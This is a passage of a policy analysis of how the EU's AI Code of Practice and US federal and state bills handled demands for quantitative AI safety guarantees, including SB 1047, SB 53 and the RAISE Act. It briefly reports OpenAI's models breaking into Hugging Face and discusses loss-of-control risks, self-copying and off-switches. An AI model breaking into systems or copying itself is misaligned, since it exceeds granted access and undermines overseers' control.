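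Other civil-society groups had different priorities. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the drafters had left discrimination and privacy off the list of risks that every company must assess, although large-scale discrimination had been on that list in the first draft. These harms are among the easier ones to measure because they happen often enough to count. Gaia Marcus, who directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the code to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. Marcus compared general-purpose models to car engines because thousands of applications are built on them.

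### What industry wanted

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues for lighter duties on AI companies. Its main requests are optional external assessment, fewer overlapping commitments and no duty to report near misses. It doesn't mention numerical thresholds.

The results were mixed. The paper asked for harmful manipulation to be taken off the list of compulsory risks because it depends on how people use a model, but it stayed on. Companies must also still consider near misses when identifying risks, and must give independent evaluators free access to a model after release unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. But the third draft would have required an early assessment of each model's risks, four weeks after the company notified the authorities. The paper called this premature,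 and the final text has companies assess their overall safety framework instead.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* shows that not every company objected to rules about acceptable risk. The firm, which hosts openly published models, welcomed the third draft's measure on risk acceptance criteria because the measure would make release decisions more transparent. It did object to two of the categories of systemic risk.

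### How the wording changed

The table compares three versions of the clauses that matter most for a quantitative guarantee.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Find the pathways to harm and "the probability of such risks materialising" | Estimate "the level of risk", with quantitative or qualitative techniques | Estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or words |
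| Risk tiers | Based on severity | Based on capabilities, expected harm or other terms, on a common scale where possible | Based on capabilities and measurable; risk estimates are an optional addition |
| Who decides what is unacceptable | The company | The company, following any guidance from the EU's AI Office | The company, which must justify its criteria |
| Safety margin | None | The company allows for one when it explains why its safeguards are enough | Compulsory for every decision on whether a risk is acceptable, but with no set size |

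The second draft came closest to FLI's position on who sets the limit. Under that draft, companies would have put their risk tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and followed AI Office guidance on "the choice of unacceptable level of risk". A public authority could then have set one limit for the whole industry. The final measure on acceptance criteria mentions neither a common scale nor such guidance. Under a general clause, signatories still interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, so the Office could try to set a level that way. But a company could reply that the measure leaves the choice to the company.

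The drafters came closest to a probability limit in the principles at the front of the first two drafts. For severe risks, they imagined companies either taking action or having "to robustly demonstrate an extremely rare likelihood" of the harm. This put the burden on companies to prove that the harm was improbable. But the drafters gave no number, used the phrase only to illustrate their approach, and presented the demonstration as an alternative to mitigation. The phrase is missing from the third draft.

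The second draft also had "key performance indicators" with numerical targets, which the drafters removed in March. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100 per cent. Another was the percentage of the most important tests that a company repeated every six months. These targets did not limit risk, although they are easy to mistake for risk limits. A company could have met both with a very dangerous model, so the campaign lost little when they were removed.

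The drafters included probability in the first draft's measure on risk analysis, replaced it with "the level of risk" in the second, and restored it in the third, where companies commit to understanding "the severity and probability" of each risk. In the final text, companies must estimate both. The drafters also added examples of acceptable formats, including a score such as "moderate", a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

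The final text also lists "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour as an example of a safety mitigation. The wording is very close to that of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Bengio chaired the group responsible for this part of the code. But these techniques are only one of eight examples, alongside filtering training data and limiting who can use a model, and signatories can choose others.

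The drafters also weakened the role of outsiders. The first draft required a company to specify when its decisions would need input or authorisation from bodies such as the AI Office, while the final text only requires it to describe whether and how outsiders influence its decisions.

### Which changes came from submissions?

The drafters explained some changes in notes to the second draft but attributed them only to "some respondents", so the notes can't show that FLI or SaferAI secured a particular clause, or that a specific company had one removed.

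The first draft required a company to give the AI Office the same safety report that it used for its own decisions. The drafters dropped this requirement after respondents warned that legal departments might insist on approving research into risks before staff could start it. If Campos is right that some companies estimate probabilities in private, the change could have let them keep the numbers for executives and send regulators a vaguer version. The final text limits this by requiring companies to report their estimates and any information relevant to understanding them.

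Respondents also said the first draft's safety framework was unclear. In response, the drafters collected the scattered requirements into one set of measures, including the one on risk tiers. This explains why the second draft has a separate measure on tiers, but not why the drafters added expected harm or a common scale.

The drafters gave a different reason for allowing both quantitative and qualitative estimates. They wanted to follow existing risk management standards without imposing "an overly fixed process" on a new technology. That sounds like their own judgement. On dropping the performance indicators, they said only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and they didn't explain in their opening statement to the third draft why "extremely rare likelihood" disappeared.

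The final tiers are much like the compromise that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had proposed. Anderljung's role as vice-chair may have contributed to the similarity, but the drafters could also have drawn on the companies' own frameworks, which already used capability thresholds.

### What a signatory has to do

A company about to release a model that is good at hacking must already have a safety framework with tiers for each systemic risk, and must send the framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For hacking, the company might define a tier as the model solving 70 per cent of a fixed set of tasks.

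The company then writes scenarios for how the model could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. To leave a safety margin, it might treat a score of 60 per cent as if the model had reached the tier. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This requirement applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it, whereas FLI's standard doesn't mention internal use.

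Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also compare the risks with and without the company's safeguards, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. FLI's tier 2 has no equivalent list of what a submission must contain.

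AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* identifies required risk estimation as the code's main improvement on earlier practice. Companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself. The code requires them to estimate it, even if the estimate is a single word.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own risk tolerance but have to define it in advance, so they can't relax it to release a particular model. This constraint is real but fairly loose, because a company can update its framework at any time if it records the change and the reason and tells the AI Office. It could therefore raise the hacking tier from 70 to 80 per cent a few months before its next release. It would have to justify the new figure, but the Office has no figure of its own to compare it with.

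Estimates in words also make one of the duties hard to carry out. A company must decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. Suppose it rates all four compulsory risks "unlikely". If that means a 5 per cent chance of each and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19 per cent.

If "unlikely" means 0.1 per cent, the total is only 0.4 per cent. The company has to decide, at least roughly, what number "unlikely" stands for before it can tell whether the combined risk is acceptable.

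Another phrase in the same measure may help campaigners more. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk estimation methods", and Campos expects the AI Office to update what counts as state of the art. If quantitative models like SaferAI's became reliable and common, a company that described a risk only as "moderate" would find it harder to argue that its method was up to date. The measure would still allow the company to express its estimate in words, so the Office would have to challenge the method used to produce the estimate.

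The drafters also invoked the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. FLI would conclude from this principle that a company should wait until it has better evidence, but the drafters concluded only that companies should take trends in AI research and adoption into account when they identify risks.

### Who signed, and who enforces it

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*. Campos's list of signatories from August 2025 also includes Amazon and xAI. Meta must still comply with the AI Act. Campos expected Meta to look for convenient readings of the law, perhaps by asking people who download its models not to deploy them in the EU, and expected the AI Office to reject those readings.

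The duties on these companies took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't penalise anyone for breaching them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion.

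The AI Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, delays the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). But enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which the code covers, went ahead on schedule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler sees the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in dealings with the Office and had found it "very cooperative" until then.

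The Office has the legal power to question a weak risk estimate but may not have enough people to do it often. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). These staff have to check the work of several companies that release new models every few months.

The Office also depends on what companies tell it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. If a regulator can miss an incident that has already happened, it will have even more trouble noticing that a company has left a possible incident out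 of its risk estimate.

### Have the estimates appeared?

Signatories appear to have published few, if any, numerical estimates. Five of the companies in FLI's 2026 Index have signed the code. By June, about ten months after most of them signed, FLI's staff had found no published bound from any of them. Anthropic's August risk report still states its main claims in words rather than numbers, as the code allows.

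xAI's published numbers don't fill the gap either. They are measurable, as the code's tiers must be, but they measure how a model behaves, whereas signatories have to define their tiers by what a model can do. xAI could use its numbers alongside such tiers but not in place of them.

The full Model Reports might contain more, because companies send them to the AI Office and publish only summaries. In 2025 Campos doubted that the summaries would include risk estimates, given companies' worries about publicity, but thought it "extremely valuable" for governments to have the estimates. The Office may already hold percentages that no outsider has seen. That would partly meet FLI's demand that a regulator check the evidence, but the Office would still have no authorised risk level to check it against, and independent researchers couldn't test the assumptions behind the numbers.

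## What have American legislators and officials done with the demand?

No American law requires an AI developer to prove that its system is safe or to set a numerical upper bound on its risk. California came closest in early 2024, with a bill that called for developers to rule out dangerous capabilities before training a model. Its author weakened that standard twice, but the governor still vetoed the bill. The state laws that followed require developers to publish safety policies, report serious incidents and, in Illinois from 2028, undergo an outside audit.

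### What Congress heard

Stuart Russell raised provable safety in the Senate on 25 July 2023, at a hearing of a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he argued that AI should follow the same rule as aircraft and medicines, with providers having to show that their products "demonstrably meet specified safety criteria" before anyone sells them. He would keep this rule even if providers could not meet it ("If that's not possible, so be it").

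Russell also conceded that nobody knew how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only systems that threaten human existence. For the time being, he proposed a list of forbidden behaviours, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. A system that did any of these would be taken off the market. He called such rules necessary but not sufficient for safety. Proof would come later, once researchers had developed AI that is "provably safe and beneficial, which can then be mandated". FLI's tier 3, by contrast, requires the proof before anyone knows how to supply it.

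Russell proposed using proofs against people who ignore the law. Computers could be made to run only programs that carry their own proof of safety, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro developed in their paper that September. A first version would check only for an authorised producer's signature. Russell acknowledged that the change would be a huge task for governments, industry and users.

At the hearing, he told the senators that he preferred "mathematical guarantees rather than just best-effort guarantees" (U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). To support this, he said nuclear limits had tightened from one major accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 million, which doesn't match the NRC's own history. Blumenthal then gave the floor to Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who asked where most AI chips are made. No senator returned to mathematical guarantees or asked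 Yoshua Bengio, another witness, about his estimate that good regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100".

The senators were more interested in tools they already knew. Blumenthal wanted a new agency, licences for high-risk development and independent testing. He asked about "safety brakes" that would shut down a dangerous system, and all three witnesses nodded when he suggested compulsory incident reports. He didn't expect a pause in AI development. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities, even Russell chose an agency and the power to remove offending systems from the market, and didn't include proof.

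The third witness, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, made an argument that supports FLI's case for quantifying risk. He warned that if regulators couldn't measure the risks, their approval would be "a rubber stamp". He proposed public funding for research on measurement, alongside a testing regime that Congress could start building at once.

Three months later, Tegmark used stronger language in his written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum. He wrote that the developer should have to prove that a system is suitable for deployment, and that "if such proof cannot be provided, the system should not be deployed". But he meant proof in the everyday sense. Under his plan, auditors would check that a system poses no "undue risk" and that its expected benefits outweigh its harms, which is close to how the FDA judges a drug.

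He wanted no licences issued for "uncontrollable" AI until Congress could be "absolutely certain" that protocols would keep it in check. Since he defined these systems as ones that humans cannot effectively control, no protocol could qualify, and the condition amounts to a permanent ban. The statement ends by envisioning systems that are "provably safe and controllable", but none of its five recommendations asks for a mathematical proof or a limit on the probability of harm. One does ask for research into quantifying risk.

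The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* reports that Tegmark was among 23 experts at that session, and that he welcomed the senators' bipartisan spirit but complained that Congress was moving too slowly. The forums also included people who saw no emergency. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, the computer scientist compared AI to electricity and described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped". On that view, it makes little sense to demand proof that a model is safe in general, because the danger depends on what people do with it, though the comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent that chooses its own next step.

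Outside the forum, FLI supported a more conventional rule. Encode Justice and FLI's *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023) backed a tiered federal licensing system like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. The forums led instead to a roadmap of recommendations for Senate committees in May 2024. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Tegmark welcomed the roadmap's recognition of the risks from AGI, but said companies were still racing "without meaningful guardrails or oversight".

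### A submission for a new administration

By March 2025 Donald Trump was back in the White House, and FLI had changed its language to suit. Its submission, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), opens with a section on protecting the presidency from "power loss to an out-of-control AI". Jason Van Beek, FLI's chief lobbyist, had spent 20 years advising John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. In the submission, FLI also asks the administration to consult religious communities and keep AI free of "engineered social agendas".

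Its central request is a moratorium on developing systems that might escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves. Every advanced system would need an off-switch that halts it automatically when it behaves dangerously, and only a person could turn it back on. The most capable systems would also need a dead man's switch, which stops them unless someone keeps renewing permission. Van Beek also asks for a ban on models with superhuman persuasion, a whistleblower programme and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical security incidents.

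FLI asked for neither a proof nor a numerical bound in the submission, although it had published its tiered standard a month earlier. Developers would have to test their off-switches regularly, which is a qualitative guarantee. Officials would still have to decide which systems the moratorium covers because of their "potential to escape human control", and a risk estimate is one of the few things that could help them.

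The White House's July 2025 action plan included research on AI control and evaluations of national-security risks, but no moratorium and no compulsory off-switch. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk from April 2025, FLI's policy director blames company lobbying for much of Washington's reluctance (Brakel, 2025). Brakel argues that firms including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft distract officials with minor issues, portray regulation as surrender to China, and press for federal law that would override state laws.

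### How SB 1047 lost its assurance

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill centred on a "positive safety determination". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, a developer could make this determination if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that couldn't do so would have further duties, including having a safety protocol and being able to shut the model down.

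This guarantee was demanding but qualitative, since "reasonably exclude" specifies no numerical limit. It put the burden on the developer and came before training, when nobody could yet test the model.

CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, called the requirements "confusing and infeasible" and argued that AI safety was a matter for federal law. That April, an amended version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to seek one. The final bill had no such exemption.

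The larger change came in August, when Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Until then, a developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* justifies the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. FLI starts from the same fact and concludes that such models should stay off the market.

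Assurance requires a developer to have grounds for believing that the protocol will work. A developer can meet the standard of reasonable care by taking every precaution that a sensible company would take, even if it has no idea how likely a disaster is. Reasonable care is also the ordinary test for negligence in American law, where the person suing normally has to show that the defendant fell short. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the final version in *Guide to SB 1047* that "No one ever has to 'prove' anything".

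Numbers can still matter under that test. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. For a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage, a safeguard that lowers the probability by 1 in 100 is worth up to $5 million. If it lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, it is worth only $50,000. A court trying to apply the formula to an AI developer would need the same estimates that tier 2 demands, but the bill didn't require anyone to calculate them in advance.

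The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and existing models that a developer had spent more than $10 million modifying. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that it aimed to prevent harms including mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing over $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to publish statements about their safety testing, and the state's attorney general could have sued after a catastrophe. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many of the August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then cautiously favoured the bill.

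Weakening the standard didn't win over the bill's opponents. The state Senate had passed the earlier version 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). FastDemocracy records that the final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Meta had warned lawmakers in a letter, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist".

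Meta's point about missing standards was a good argument against the original test, since no accepted method existed for ruling out a hazardous capability. It was weaker against the reasonable care standard, because courts routinely apply that standard to new technologies, hearing expert witnesses on what a careful company would have done.

FLI supported SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people would use them, and that it could give the public false confidence about smaller ones. FLI's tiers avoid part of this problem because they depend mainly on what a system can do.

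### The laws that passed

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, dropped the duty of care. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no limit on the probability of such an incident, so each company may choose its own.

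Four days after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute published a statement celebrating "breakthrough AI safety legislation", presumably referring to this law. It had good reason to be pleased, because companies could previously abandon their safety frameworks without telling anyone. But SB 53 falls far short of the standard FLI had published that February.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The legislature's original version would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy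 Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

The RAISE Act's opponents opposed its sponsor as well as its text. Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the law, when he ran for Congress. Bores lost, but Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that this was hardly a victory for the fund, because the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

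Illinois has gone furthest, with SB 315 requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law otherwise resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* in July 2026 that no other state requires such audits. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits in California from 2026.

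If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promises little will pass easily. Under FLI's tier 1, by contrast, a public authority examines the AI system itself. The Illinois audits could still make stricter rules easier to introduce later, because they would create a profession of auditors with access to the evidence and experience judging it.

FLI's position on the New York and Illinois laws is less clear than its support for SB 1047. Brakel has criticized companies for trying to override state laws, which at least implies that FLI wants states to remain free to pass them. The companies reply that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow and that Congress should write a single set, but their argument is weaker because Congress has not done so.

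### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The two senators from the 2023 hearing introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

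This bill comes closest of all these measures to requiring a number. The department would collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents" for each system, using teams of attackers as skilled as real criminals. But the bill sets no acceptable likelihood, and a developer that had cooperated could release its model even if the department's report was alarming. Reason (2025) overstates the programme by calling it "testing and approval", since a developer needs only to participate.

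The bill's definitions would make the likelihood of a "loss-of-control scenario" hard to interpret. The term includes any case in which an AI "behaves contrary to its instruction". If a developer told its chatbot to keep answers short and the chatbot failed to do so once in 10,000 conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 loss-of-control scenarios a day. The department would have to separate trivial incidents from dangerous ones before Congress could learn much about catastrophe from its figures.

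The department would recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including possible standards, certification and licensing. Hawley and Blumenthal would therefore collect evidence first and choose a standard afterwards, much as nuclear regulation developed. This approach is easier to defend than a numerical limit that nobody can yet apply, but dangerous systems could go on sale in the meantime.

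Hawley's office said the bill would provide "real transparency" in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, published *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), in which one of its analysts called the bill "an exciting step" with a few small flaws. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the White House was warning at the time that regulation could hold back innovation and help China. FLI had supported the senators' earlier licensing plan but doesn't seem to have taken a prominent position on this bill.

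None of the measures in the table demands a mathematical proof or a numerical limit on risk.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Kind of demand | FLI's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first version (California) | Replaced by amendment in 2024 | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities or accept further duties | Assurance, without a number | Supported the bill |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed in September 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Reasonable care, disclosure and audit | Supported |
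| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Disclosure | Apparently welcomed |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Disclosure | Unclear |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same, with annual audits from 2028 | Disclosure and audit | Unclear |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (federal) | Not enacted | Submit advanced systems to federal testing before release | Disclosure and government testing | Unclear; backed an earlier licensing plan |

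### From proof to prohibition

In October 2025, FLI made a simpler public demand in its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support. FLI recruited faith leaders, actors and national-security staff as well as AI researchers. Three days earlier, it had released a survey in which three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI, preferably like the oversight of medicines.

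For superintelligence, the Statement replaces the demand for proof with a demand for scientific consensus and public support. A developer with a valid proof of control could still face the ban if the public didn't want the system built, and scientists could reach a consensus without a proof. A company also can't submit a consensus to a regulator. The Statement has no procedure for deciding which scientists count or how many dissenters are too many.

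In other ways the Statement is stricter than FLI's standard. It would ban development, whereas tier 3 lets a company train a system under an approved plan and supply the proof before deployment. It also keeps the burden on those who want to build, since the ban would stay in place if scientists can't agree. If Russell is right about black boxes, tier 3 already amounts to a ban on the most capable systems, and the Statement makes that ban explicit.

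The Statement doesn't replace FLI's demands about less capable systems. It gives no guidance to a regulator who must decide whether to allow this year's coding agent, and FLI has not withdrawn the tiers meant to guide that decision.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI endorsed that March, moves the public message further from technical evidence. Its stated purpose is "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence", which is also the goal that a tier 3 proof would serve, so the declaration is compatible with FLI's standard. But it campaigns on the goal rather than the method of demonstrating it, which relaxes the demand as a public message. The endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, and such groups can agree on the goal without having any view on formal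 verification.

This is probably good politics, because bans and off-switches have attracted politicians in a way that risk bounds have not. During the 2026 campaign Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, and Hashim and Irwin mention an AI Kill Switch Act in the House with a Republican co-sponsor. But legislators who adopt a ban or an off-switch will still need a test for which systems are too dangerous to build, or for whether the switch works.

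### Federal policy in December 2026

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary agreements. FLI's president called an executive order of June 2026 a step in the right direction, but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading to readers of FLI's Statement because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November in *What's In A Name?*.

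The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and asked Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting, according to Hashim and Irwin.

The accord was given deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

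The auditors will therefore start a month before the standards exist. That may be harmless, since an audit takes time to prepare, but it gives the companies and their auditors a chance to influence the minimum. In FLI's terms, the accord offers at most a qualitative guarantee, and because it is voluntary, a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. Even so, six rival companies have accepted outside auditors at the request of an administration that had warned against regulation a year earlier.

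Congress may now want more, as Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, strong legislation is now much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lapses with the old Congress on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and could add the pass mark that the first version lacked.
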